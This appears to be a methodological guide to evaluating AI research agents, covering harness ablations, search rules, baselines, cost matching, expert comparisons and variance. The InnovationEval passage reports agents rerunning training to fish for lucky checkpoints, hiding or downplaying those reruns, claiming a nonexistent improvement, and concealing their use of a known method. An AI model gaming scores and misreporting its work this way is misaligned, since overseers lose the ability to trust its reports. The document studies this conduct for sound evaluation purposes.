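*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, published in October 2026, tests one part of the harness at a time with much newer models. Its tasks are 29 or 30 MLE-bench competitions. Every run has one A100 GPU and 12 processor cores, and the backbone model is GLM 5.2 unless stated otherwise. The main score is the agent's percentile rank among the human entrants (higher is better).

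The first comparison is between two ways for a model to produce one solution in six hours. In the chat version, the model gets the task and an automatic summary of the data, and can reply only with a complete script. The harness runs the script and returns any errors. In the coding session, the model can open files, run small tests and fix problems as it goes, before one full training run.

Letting the model work in a coding session had the largest effect the team measured. Scores rose substantially for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and the much smaller Gemma 4 also improved. With or without a session, the model can make as many corrections as fit into six hours, so the limit on debugging attempts can't explain the gain. In a session, the model can look at the data before writing any code and test a single line without running the whole script. An agent's access to its environment may therefore matter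 more than the exact cap on debugging attempts.

### Four search rules and one long session

The team next asked whether a harness should choose which solution the agent works on. It gave the agent 24 hours, divided into separate coding sessions, and compared four rules for starting each new session:

- Chain continues from the latest solution.
- Greedy continues from the solution with the best validation score.
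- Best-of-N starts from nothing every time and takes the best result at the end.
- UCB1 balances good solutions against neglected ones.

UCB1 computes a priority for each solution and continues from the highest:

priority = *rank* / (*N* − 1) + 0.75 × √( ln(*N* + 1) / (*c* + 1) )

Here *N* is the number of solutions so far and *c* is the number of sessions that have already started from the solution being ranked. The rank runs from 0 for the worst validation score to *N* − 1 for the best, and a solution gets credit for the best score among its descendants. With ten solutions, the top-ranked one has a priority of 1.52 if four sessions have already started from it. A solution of rank 5 that no session has started from has a priority of 1.72, so the agent works on that one next.

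Finally, the team removed the rule altogether. In this version, called Malena, the agent works in one session for all 24 hours and chooses what to try. If it stops early, the harness reports the remaining time and prompts it to continue.

All of these agents produce several submissions, so the tester has to decide which one counts. The self-selected score is the test score of the submission with the best validation score, which is the submission a user would get. The oracle score is the highest score that any of the submissions gets on the hidden test data. The table gives both as average percentiles, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

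| Method | Self-selected | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 (66.7–71.8) | 71.2 (69.0–73.5) | 1.9 (0.8–3.2) |
| UCB1 | 66.9 (64.3–69.4) | 70.9 (68.5–73.4) | 4.0 (2.5–5.4) |
| Greedy | 66.2 (63.4–68.7) | 69.0 (67.3–70.6) | 2.8 (1.0–5.1) |
| Chain | 64.7 (62.0–67.4) | 66.9 (64.1–69.6) | 2.2 (1.4–2.9) |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 (61.2–67.1) | 71.0 (69.5–72.7) | 6.8 (4.3–9.6) |

No search rule was significantly better than another. The largest difference in self-selected scores was UCB1's lead of 2.7 points over Best-of-N, with an interval from −1.4 to 6.6. Malena won significantly more medals than each of the four. Its lead in percentile was significant over Chain and Best-of-N but not over UCB1 and Greedy.

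Best-of-N and Malena have almost the same oracle score, but Best-of-N loses nearly seven points when it has to choose among its own attempts. Reporting only the oracle score would therefore make the two look equal. The team suspects the loss happens because each fresh session splits the data differently, which makes the validation scores hard to compare. A model that scores 0.92 on an easy split may be worse than one that scores 0.90 on a hard split.

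In a 12-hour experiment, the team gave all sessions the same starting solution and validation split, and the gap shrank from 5.4 to 2.0 points. However, the oracle score also fell, from 68.0 to 63.3, and the self-selected score did not improve. A smaller gap is therefore no advantage if it comes from worse candidates.

### More agents

A harness can also divide the work among several agents. The team tried this on 14 of the harder tasks, again allowing 24 hours. The parallel agents shared one machine, so they had no more hardware than the single agent.

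| Set-up | Self-selected percentile | Oracle percentile | Self-selected medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 (62.5–70.0) | 69.3 (65.8–72.1) | 55.7% (48.2–62.9) |
| One agent, encouraged to use subagents | 63.6 (59.3–68.3) | 67.4 (63.2–72.0) | 45.2% (38.1–54.8) |
| Three separate agents | 67.8 (64.6–70.6) | 71.8 (69.3–73.8) | 52.4% (42.8–61.9) |
| Three agents that can message one another | 58.9 (53.5–64.1) | 68.6 (65.8–71.1) | 33.3% (23.8–40.5) |

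Neither subagents nor separate parallel agents made a significant difference. The three agents that exchanged messages did significantly worse than one agent, mostly because they selected poorly among their submissions. Their best submissions were nearly as good as the single agent's, but their self-selected scores were almost ten points below their oracle scores. The experiments covered only simple forms of coordination, so a better-organised group might still beat one agent.

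### A plain session against four elaborate harnesses

The ablations used simplified versions of each idea. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* also compares Malena with four complete systems, using the same backbones, time and hardware. MLEvolve searches a tree of scripts that the model writes in single replies. In Arbor, a coordinator keeps a tree of ideas and assigns an agent to test each one. AiScientist runs one controlling conversation that can start subagents and keeps its notes in files. ScienceFlow runs exploratory workers in parallel. The table shows self-selected medal rates on 30 tasks, in percent.

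| Harness | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0 (55.6–64.4) | 62.5 (58.3–66.7) | 44.4 (37.8–51.1) | 17.8 (14.4–21.1) |
| Arbor | 60.0 (56.7–63.3) | 45.8 (41.7–50.0) | 50.0 (45.6–54.4) | No result |
| AiScientist | 52.2 (46.7–57.8) | 47.1 (42.3–52.2) | 45.6 (40.0–51.1) | 20.0 (15.6–24.4) |
| MLEvolve | 50.0 (46.7–54.4) | 39.2 (35.0–42.5) | 26.7 (21.1–32.2) | 22.2 (17.8–26.7) |
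| ScienceFlow | No result | 24.4 (18.9–30.0) | 34.4 (28.9–40.0) | No result |

With GLM 5.2, Malena beat all four elaborate harnesses by a wide margin. With Kimi K3, it tied with Arbor on medals, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor's slight lead was not significant. The elaborate harnesses therefore gave no significant advantage with the three stronger backbones. How they select a submission also explains part of this. With Kimi K3, MLEvolve's oracle medal rate was 63.3 percent, close to Malena's 65.6 percent, but it fell to 50.0 percent when the harness had to pick a submission.

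Gemma 4 31B, the smallest backbone, was the exception. With it, MLEvolve's average percentile was 42.9 and Malena's was 32.4, a difference of 10.5 points (6.4 to 14.7), though their medal rates did not differ significantly. The team's explanation is that stronger models no longer need a harness to organise the work, because developers now train them to plan, run and debug code over long sessions. This fits the results for the DeepSeek V4 models, whose preview versions did about as well in a chat as in a coding session, while the final versions, which had more of this training, did clearly better in a session.

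Gemma's context window may also have limited its performance, because it holds only 256,000 tokens and Gemma has to work from summaries after that. To test the effect of a smaller window, the team cut GLM 5.2's from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten tasks. Its medal rate fell from 57.5 to 50.0 percent, but the intervals overlap widely. A long history may therefore be a smaller problem for newer models than it seemed to be in ResearchGym.

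Malena's lead may be overstated. The team that ran the comparison also built Malena, and it tested the design on nearly the same competitions. The intervals hold the 30 tasks fixed, so they cover variation between repeated runs but not between tasks. On 40 other tasks, drawn from papers in Nature journals, Malena and AiScientist were about equal. With Kimi K3, Malena beat the published result on 26.7 percent of tasks and AiScientist on 27.1 percent. With GLM 5.2, the figures were 21.7 percent for Malena and 17.5 percent for AiScientist.

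The team fixed faults that made two competing systems, MLEvolve and ScienceFlow, fail with GLM 5.2. It also found that the choice of reasoning effort could ruin a result. On a set of ten tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve tried 18.5 solutions per run and won no medals at maximum effort, but tried 62.8 and won medals in 25 percent of runs at medium effort. A tester who had kept the maximum setting would have blamed the harness for a poor result caused by the setting.

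Agents given equal time can also differ in cost. With GLM 5.2, a run of Malena cost about $12 in model calls and a run of AiScientist about $2, because Malena sends its whole history to the model at every turn. Renting the GPU for 24 hours costs between $24 and $85, so the difference matters less here than it would in experiments that need little computing.

### How the time limit changes the comparison

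The same study tracked each harness's best submission so far over the 24 hours. With GLM 5.2, scores rose quickly for a few hours and flattened after 5 to 10 hours, with occasional later jumps. AiScientist trailed for most of the run and caught up in the last four hours, so a 20-hour limit would have made it look considerably worse. These are oracle scores, and a user would get somewhat lower ones.

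The team also ran Malena with several different time limits, using a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Longer limits gave better final scores. Agents with different limits also had different scores after the same number of hours, even though their instructions were otherwise almost identical. The agents evidently plan for the time they have, which confirms that a pilot needs separate runs at the shorter limits.

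### Search strategies under a step limit

Zou and colleagues held more of the harness constant in FML-bench, where all six agents used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same environment, and differed only in how they decided what to try next. Each agent had 100 steps on each of 18 machine-learning research tasks, and the team ran everything three times. The score is the improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the metric's full range, or zero if the result is worse than the baseline. Raising accuracy from 80 to 83 percent scores 0.03.

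| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the validation score improves | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that alternates between improving and debugging | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves a population of programs | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Works through a list of separate ideas | 0.132 |
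| AIRA | Tree search that balances good and neglected branches | 0.132 |

The most complicated strategy and the simplest one tied. The gaps lower in the ranking depend heavily on a few tasks. A privacy task and a continual-learning task together account for about two thirds of the difference between The AI Scientist v2 and AIRA. The top agents' results on the continual-learning task varied greatly between the three rounds.

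Autoresearch did best on tasks where small changes often help, and came sixth on tasks where they rarely do. Zou and colleagues used this finding to build a seventh agent, which starts like Autoresearch and branches out when it stops improving. It scored 0.208, which is promising, but they tested it on the same 18 tasks whose results they had seen before designing it.

FML-bench also supports the lesson from ScienceAgentBench. The AI Scientist v2 had the lowest share of valid steps, 73 percent, but the highest score. Across all 324 runs, neither the share of valid steps nor the variety of code an agent tried was significantly related to the final result. In an earlier version with eight tasks, Zou and colleagues had reported that more varied exploration was associated with better performance.

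### Added instructions that did help

Zhong and colleagues nearly doubled the average gains of two agents with a small addition to the harness. After watching agents work on AGENT4SCI, they wrote three short documents, called skills, that an agent loads during a run. The first contains instructions to read the literature and prefer bold ideas to tuning. The second covers how to keep all the GPUs busy. The third contains instructions for the agent to check every hour whether it is still trying anything new. With these skills, the average gain of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 10.4 to 20.1 percent, and that of Codex with GPT-5.4 from 4.4 to 8.1 percent.

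Opus improved on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, which would almost never happen by chance. A few large gains account for much of the average improvement, and the median rose less, from 5.6 to 8.5 percent. Codex improved on only 12 benchmarks, and it would do at least that well about a quarter of the time if the skills did nothing.

These results seem to contradict *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, which tested similar additions. Adding eight skills with general advice on machine-learning competitions changed the average percentile by −0.8 points (−5.2 to 3.9). Reminders of the elapsed time lowered it by 5.5 points (0.7 to 10.7), and reminders to use idle hardware lowered it by 7.8 (1.7 to 13.9).

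Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each team added and the settings they tested it in. Zhong and colleagues wrote their skills to correct faults they had seen in these agents, while general advice on competitions may only repeat what a strong model already knows. Zhong's agents also had eight GPUs that often stood idle, while those in the other study had one. Scientific benchmarks may also leave more room for new ideas than old Kaggle competitions do. On the power grid task, for example, Opus with skills made the physical laws of the grid its main training target, and its gain rose from 64.4 to 91.0 percent.

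But Zhong and colleagues tested the skills on the same benchmarks where they had observed the faults, so the gain could be smaller on new ones. They also tested all three skills together, so the hourly questions may have done nothing, or even some harm, while the other two produced the gain. Adding one skill at a time on new benchmarks would show how much each contributes and whether the gain holds there.

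These results are consistent with the finding that elaborate search adds little to a strong backbone, because the skills change only the agent's instructions and leave it in a single session. FML-bench's results also suggest this, although its shared editor makes each change with a single model call, so no agent could work the way Malena does. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that removing the agents' own editors may have lowered their scores.

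### Setting and reporting the cap

In most tests, a time or money limit makes a separate cap on debugging attempts unnecessary. Under a time limit, a crash at the start of training uses two minutes of the classifier agent's time and a crash at the end uses 50, whereas a cap counts each as one attempt. If the tester is worried about endless loops, the harness can stop an agent that gets the same error five times in a row.

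A tester who does want a cap can find a reasonable one by running a pilot without it. The harness records, after every attempt, whether the code ran and whether the result was correct. For 20 pilot runs of the classifier agent, the record might look like this, with invented figures:

| Debugging attempts | Runs with working code | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Up to 3 | 11 | 5 |
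| Up to 10 | 17 | 8 |
| Up to 20 | 18 | 8 |

A cap of three attempts would lose three of the eight correct results. Attempts after the tenth produced one more working program but no more correct results, so a cap slightly above ten would do little harm. The tester should repeat some runs with the cap in place, because an agent told it has few attempts may check its code more carefully before running it.

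Attempts spent installing software should not count toward the limit unless the test is meant to measure installation. Software problems were the second most common fault in EXP-Bench. Kim and colleagues avoided many such problems by giving the agent an environment in which the original code already ran.

A plain coding session with file access and a way to run programs is a sensible standard harness for comparing strong backbones. A developer who offers a more elaborate harness should also report the plain session's score with the same backbone, time and hardware. The tester should also try a more structured harness with small backbones, since their scores in a plain session may understate what they can do.

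The published report should specify what counts as an attempt, how much of the error output the agent sees and what the harness does automatically. It should give the execution rate alongside the success rate, and the self-selected score, as the main result, alongside the oracle score. It should also list the runs that ended because they reached the cap, with the last error in each. If most of those errors are missing packages, the tester should repair the environment and repeat the runs before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

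## Choosing and reporting baselines

Suppose an agent raises a classifier's accuracy from 80 to 83 percent. The tester then runs an ordinary search over learning rates and batch sizes on the original script, using the same hardware and number of hours as the agent. The script reaches 82.5 percent, which reduces the agent's lead from 3 points to 0.5.

The agent improved the files it was given by 3 points, 0.5 points more than a search program could without a language model. On 10,000 test photographs, the standard error of such a difference can be as large as 0.5 points, so the agent's lead over the search program may be due to chance.

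The search is a fair baseline for judging the agent, which could have spent its own hours on tuning, but a less fair one for judging the agent's idea. If the agent wrote a new loss function and never adjusted the learning rate, the same search might bring its version up to 84. A fair comparison therefore requires equal budgets if the claim is about the agent, and equal tuning of both versions if it is about the new method.

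Each baseline rules out a different explanation for a good score:

| Baseline | What a clear lead over it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched starting code, rerun | The agent achieved nothing | Simple tuning would have done as well |
| Published method, rerun on the same hardware | The lead comes from different data, software or machines | The published method was poorly tuned |
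| Hyperparameter search with the same budget | The gain is only tuning | The gain comes from other standard engineering |
| Repeated independent runs of a simple agent | The gain comes from having more attempts | The simple agent was a weak one |
| A plain agent in a single session | The backbone would have done as well without the harness | The gain depends on this backbone |
| Human experts with a stated budget | These people did better with the same resources | Other experts, or the same ones with more time, would do better |

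### Rerunning the starting code and the published method

Comparing an agent with a baseline's published score instead of rerunning the baseline can make a loss look like a win. When Zhong and colleagues reran the published models for AGENT4SCI, six of the 20 scores differed from those in the papers by more than chance. One benchmark, on identifying crops in satellite images, came without training code, so the team wrote its own from the paper's description. The rerun scored 45.9, compared with 43.1 in the paper. Codex then scored 44.6, which is 3.5 percent better than the published score but 2.8 percent worse than the rerun.

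Small choices in rerunning a baseline can matter as much as the agent's work. On a benchmark that matches molecules to their mass spectra, the original researchers kept the version of their model with the lowest validation loss. Zhong and colleagues instead kept the version with the best validation score, and the baseline rose from 14.64 to 16.14. Codex scored 18.43, which is 14 percent above the rerun baseline and 26 percent above the published one. The rerun baseline is fairer because the agent can also select its models by validation score.

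### Ordinary hyperparameter search

To find out how much of the agents' gains could come from tuning, Zhong and colleagues reran Claude Opus 4.6 on six benchmarks with the same eight GPUs and 12 hours. This time the agent could only launch standard search algorithms over the settings that the starting code exposed. It could not change the loss function, the architecture or anything else in the model's structure.

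| Benchmark | Gain, unrestricted agent | Gain, search only | Share that search recovers | Had the original researchers tuned the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFDelta (power grids) | 64.4% | 4.6% | 7% | Yes |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 46.4% | 4.3% | 9% | Yes |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.9% | 1.4% | 12% | Yes |
| ATAT (changes in the brightness of stars) | 0.8% | 0.2% | 25% | Yes |
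| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% | No |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.4% | 3.5% | 47% | No |

Tuning explains little of the gain on Mars-Bench, where the agent replaced the object detector, or on PFDelta, where it changed the loss function. Its share is largest on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, at a little under half. This may be because the original researchers had used fixed settings, which left easy gains available. The last column shows that this was true of only those two of the six benchmarks. Across all of AGENT4SCI, ten of the 20 starting models have fixed settings, and the search covered only two of those ten. Tuning may therefore account for a larger share of the average gain than these six benchmarks suggest.

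The agent's new detector on Mars-Bench was a well-known model, so the search might have recovered more there if it could also have chosen among standard detectors.

On a smaller problem, an ordinary hyperparameter search can match or beat an agent. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) gave each method 50 trials on a neural network for tabular data, and the search did at least as well as the autoresearch agent on three of four datasets. The search needed no language model calls, while each agent run cost between $20 and $50. Because of that cost, the team ran the agent only once per dataset, so the comparison has no error bars. The best results came from having the agent propose new components and the ordinary search choose among them.

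*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) found the opposite on a broader set of problems, in which agents try to make language model training and inference more efficient. Its search baseline uses TPE, an algorithm that uses the results so far to pick the next settings to try. TPE did substantially worse than every agent and stopped improving early. Other researchers had designed that baseline for Karpathy's autoresearch task, and it evidently did not work as well on the broader set.

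These results are consistent if they depend mainly on how much of the possible gain comes from changing the settings. A tester can't know that in advance, and a search over settings takes only computing time, so it belongs in any test used to claim that an agent did more than tune.

### One long run or several short ones

A new agent often makes more attempts than the baselines, and extra attempts raise the best score even if the agent is no better. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) handled this well in *Fork-and-Flush*. They had noticed that separate runs of the same agent on the same task stopped improving at very different scores. In one task, eight runs ended with scores from 68 to 100, and more computing did not close the gaps. In each run, the agent seemed to settle on one kind of solution early and keep refining it.

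Their remedy splits a run into branches at fixed points:

1. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6 percent of the total budget. The harness keeps the one with the best score.
2. That agent continues alone until the run has used a third of the budget.
3. The harness makes four copies of the agent's files and gives each copy to an agent with an empty chat history. Each agent again gets about 6 percent of the budget, and the harness keeps the best.
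4. The winner continues alone, and the harness repeats the branching when the run has used two thirds of the budget.

The comparison includes two simple baselines, each with the same total budget as the method being tested. One is a single uninterrupted run, and the other is the best of four independent runs that each get a quarter of the budget. All three methods use the same backbone, tools and prompt. The grader shows its score to the agents during the run, so picking the best of four needs no hidden information, unlike picking the best of the repeated attempts in the MLE-bench experiments.

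Cai and colleagues put the 13 tasks on a common scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 |

Fork-and-flush leads the long run by 66 percent and the best of four by 44 percent, so a paper that used only the long run as a baseline would have reported a gain 1.5 times as large. The weaker baseline varies by task. The best of four had the higher average on nine tasks, the long run on three, and they tied on one. On a code-breaking task, the long run beat both the best of four and fork-and-flush. A tester who includes only one of these baselines may happen to choose the one that is easier to beat.

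The percentages also depend on the scale. Rescaling every task's scores to the same range makes a rise from 72.59 to 72.81 on one task count about as much as a doubling on another. A more robust result is that fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks.

The team then tested clearing the chat history and branching separately on 11 tasks. The ordinary run scored 0.45, clearing the history alone 0.55, branching alone 0.57, and the two together 0.71. Without the separate tests, a reader couldn't tell whether the gain came from branching or just from clearing the history.

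When a comparison leaves out simple alternatives, readers can credit the wrong part of a system for its results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves a population of programs, with two much simpler methods, each with a budget of $20 per problem. One simple method asks the model for each new program independently. The other takes earlier programs into account, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on most of nine problems. In the Arena, a minimal harness called Sequential Search ranked second with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, ahead of several elaborate harnesses.

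The closest possible baseline is the same agent with a single part removed. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) had AIDE write more first drafts and gave it a new rule for choosing what to develop. Comparing the result with the original AIDE would not separate the effects of the two changes, so the study also ran AIDE with more drafts and the old rule. Against this baseline, the new rule did better on three of nine competitions, worse on five and the same on one. Its clear benefit was reducing the number of runs that ended without any score from 33 to 15.

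When research has no score to improve, the tester can match the number of ideas each method tries. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) let agents look for unexpected patterns in 21 datasets. Its tree search and the simpler baselines, including repeated independent sampling, used the same agent and could each test 500 hypotheses. The tree search produced 5 to 29 percent more findings that changed the language model's judgment of a hypothesis. The tree search was designed to look for such findings, but the baselines used the same measure.

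### InnovationEval: an agent against a human invention

An agent can also repeat an experiment many times inside one run and report the luckiest result. This happened in a test that the research group Epoch AI calls InnovationEval, which Owen described in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 worked on post-training, the further training that a language model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text. They started from a strong existing method and tried to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human method they had never seen. In SDPO, which comes from a recent paper, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

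Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Its score is the share of the gap between the existing method and SDPO that the agent closed.

Sol achieved 35 percent under a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, so it trained for longer in any comparison that didn't control for time. When the team compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that part seems to have come from older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique made no real improvement, although Fable 5 reported one in its write-up.

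When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. In their transcripts, both recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own reruns entirely.

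Rerunning the same method and keeping the best score inflates the result, just as picking the best of many equally good versions does. If the scores from repeated trainings have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of ten will on average be 0.6 points above the mean. The matching baseline is the best of ten trainings of the old method, chosen in the same way. If the tester trains the old method only once, the difference between it and the agent's best of ten will be mostly luck.

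Epoch AI also tested the two newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name, but its write-up never mentioned SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several experiments gave negative results. The team also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

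An agent that already has the answer is a useful baseline because it helps separate a lack of ideas from difficulty carrying them out. In InnovationEval, this agent did not match SDPO, so the low scores of Sol and Fable 5 cannot be attributed to a lack of ideas alone. Carrying out the idea was also an obstacle, as it was for the ResearchGym agents that received a hint. However, InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, and other inventions may be much easier to rebuild.

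### Matching by cost

Sol's result fell by more than half once training time was counted, which shows how much a comparison depends on what it holds equal. For agents built on paid models, the most familiar choice is to hold spending equal. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) made the case for this with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Two baselines that just called GPT-4 several times solved 92.0 and 93.2 percent of the problems, for about $2.50 per pass through the set. According to the paper, such simple methods could outperform complex agents at much lower cost. Models now solve far harder tasks, but this method of comparison is still useful.

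*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) plots accuracy against cost for nine models on nine benchmarks, using 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. It marks the frontier, the agents with the highest accuracy at a given cost. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30 percent, and o4-mini scored 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost. Either can be a sensible choice, but a table listing only accuracy would show just that GPT-5 scored higher. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks.

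Like dollar budgets, these costs depend on current prices. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent after release, which would move o3 on the graph without changing what it can do. Counting tokens avoids this problem but can change which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for tokens in three of eight benchmarks but on the frontier for cost in only one, because its tokens were expensive. A report should therefore give the token count, the cost and the date of the prices. Kapoor and colleagues left out response times because they ran so many agents in parallel that providers' rate limits would have distorted the measurements.

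Even recorded costs may be wrong. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed the leaderboard's costs from its public logs. The software had counted every model call twice in 70 of 134 runs and had counted correctly in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the double counting affected only some runs, it can make the cheaper of two agents look more expensive, whereas doubling every cost would preserve their order. The maintainers confirmed the problem and added notes in October 2026, but had not recalculated the costs a month later.

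The same audit found that a grader had scored different shares of an agent's runs and its baseline's. On an airline customer-service benchmark, the leaderboard's general-purpose agent trailed a harness written for the task by 13 points on tasks that involved the airline's database. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in a certain way, and the general agent often ended it differently. Liu found that the grader had scored 51 percent of the general agent's conversations and 98 percent of the harness's, and that the leaderboard had recorded the rest as failures. When all the conversations were graded, the two tied. A tester can catch this problem by reporting the share of runs that the grader scored for each row of the table.

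For agents that run experiments, model usage is only part of the cost. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that plans how to use its remaining budget with a simple autoresearch loop. Each had 1.5 million tokens per task, including any used for planning. On 12 tasks that involved rediscovering known findings about AI, the planning agent scored 0.774 on average in 13 attempts, and the loop scored 0.702 in 27.

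The lead in score is fragile. Each method ran once per task, and without the most favourable task the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. In a repeat on six code-optimization tasks, with a smaller model and three searches per method, the averages were 0.4363 and 0.4359. The difference in the number of attempts was more robust, with 22 for the planning agent and 28 for the loop.

Fewer attempts may not save time or computation. Yu and colleagues state that they matched neither elapsed time nor processor hours. One attempt is a full cycle of coding, experiments and analysis, and may contain one short training run or many long ones. Half as many attempts could therefore use half as much GPU time as the loop, or more than the loop.

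Agents with the same token budget can differ widely in total cost. In a hypothetical example, two agents each spend $10 on tokens, but one trains a classifier five times and the other 14 times. Each training run takes 50 minutes at $2.50 per GPU-hour, so the first agent uses about $10 of GPU time and the second about $29, for totals of $20 and $39. If the second agent scores higher, the extra training runs may be the reason.

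Fork-and-flush has the same gap, because its budget counts only model tokens. Four shorter runs in parallel also finish sooner than one long run. The scores don't measure this difference, though a user in a hurry would value it.

Yu and colleagues' plain agent is a weak baseline because it stops after one attempt. Its average of 0.315 therefore does not show what an agent could achieve without planning if it used the full token budget. The relevant comparison is with the autoresearch loop. A plain single-session agent is a strong baseline only if the harness prompts it to use the available time.

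### Human experts

A human baseline is hard to interpret unless the evaluators state who the participants were and what resources they had. *TasteVal* reports this in detail. Its eight tasks measure how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. The model describes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements it.

The team recruited 24 experts with research experience in the subject of their task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature, knowing only roughly what the problem was. They worked under the same limits as the models (40 GPU-hours within 120 hours) and with the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each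 task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time the expert and the model each needed to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, averaged over six runs per task, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

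Comparing the best human attempt with an average of model runs favours the humans. But two or three attempts are a small sample of what experts can do. The interval covers variation between tasks and between the model's runs but not variation between experts, so the multiplier could be noticeably higher or lower with other experts. The tasks also give fast, clean feedback, unlike much real research.

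How a model compares with an expert baseline depends on which resource is matched. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, and an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The baseline is the better of at least two expert attempts, so it cost more than $18,000 per task. The team matched GPU time, and the model beat the baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. If the team had matched cost instead, the model could have made dozens of attempts.

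The conditions the experts worked under also limit which model results can be compared with theirs. On four tasks, the team hid the scoring method from the models, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts could see the scoring method when they did those tasks, and they might have slowed down just as much without it. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that Opus 5.0 is worse than experts at tasks with unclear goals.

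Testers who cannot hire experts can use published models or competition results as a partial substitute. Zhong and colleagues used published models because they could not get the right specialists for long enough. In 2025, the best agent in *MLRC-Bench* closed 9.3 percent of the gap between the baseline and the top human entrant in seven machine-learning research competitions. *MLS-Bench* compares agents with human-designed methods on 140 tasks and finds that agents do not yet reliably surpass those methods and are better at tuning methods than at inventing them.

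Published methods and winning entries set a high standard, but nobody knows how much work went into them. A winner is the best of everyone who entered, and may have worked on the problem for months. An agent that falls short of that standard in 12 hours may still do better than most specialists would in the same time. RE-Bench avoided this problem by giving people and agents the same time limits, though each comparison holds only for the time limit used.

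### The lines of a results table

A complete table for the classifier might look like this. The figures are invented, with GPU time at $2.50 an hour and expert time at $119 an hour.

| Line | Test accuracy | GPU-hours | Elapsed hours | Model calls or pay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code, rerun | 80.0% | 0.8 | 0.8 | None | $2 |
| Published method, rerun (86.0% in the paper) | 85.6% | 2.0 | 2.0 | None | $5 |
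| Hyperparameter search on the starting code | 82.5% | 11.7 | 11.7 | None | $29 |
| Plain agent, one long run | 82.4% | 8.0 | 12 | $12 | $32 |
| Plain agent, best of four shorter runs | 82.7% | 7.2 | 3, on four GPUs | $12 | $30 |
| Agent under test | 83.0% | 8.8 | 12 | $14 | $36 |
| Human experts, better of two | 84.0% | 20 | 12 each | $2,856 | $2,906 |

The agent scores 3 points above the starting code, 0.5 above the search, and 0.3 above four short runs of a plain agent. It scores 2.6 points below the published method, which took little compute to rerun but may have taken its inventors a year to develop.

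When a reported result is the best of several attempts, its reported cost includes all of them, and the tester chooses the best by validation score. If the agent under test trained its final version ten times and kept the best, the tester should also train the starting code ten times and keep the best.

The notes under the table should give the model versions, the date of the prices, the GPU type, the settings and ranges the search covered, and the share of runs that the grader scored. For the experts, the notes should give the number of people, their relevant experience, how long they prepared, and whether they could use AI.

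## Repeating runs and reporting the result

In the invented results table for the classifier, the agent reached 83.0 percent accuracy and an ordinary hyperparameter search reached 82.5. Suppose the tester runs the same agent four more times and gets 82.1, 83.9, 82.4 and 83.6 percent. The five runs still average 83.0 percent, but two of them score below the search. A tester who had seen only one of those two would have reported that the agent lost.

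### Where the variation comes from

A language model picks each token partly at random, so two runs of the same agent soon differ and try different solutions. If the agent trains a model, the results also vary with that model's random starting values and the order of the training examples. If the score is a running time, it also depends on what else the machine is doing. A model that grades reports may give the same report a different grade the second time.

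To measure one of these sources, the tester repeats that step and keeps everything before it fixed.

| Source | What to hold fixed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | The submission | The grading |
| Timing | The program and the machine | The timing |
| Training seeds | The submitted code | The training, with new random seeds |
| Late search | The agent's files and history at, say, hour three | The rest of the run |
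| The whole run | Task, backbone, harness and budget | Everything |

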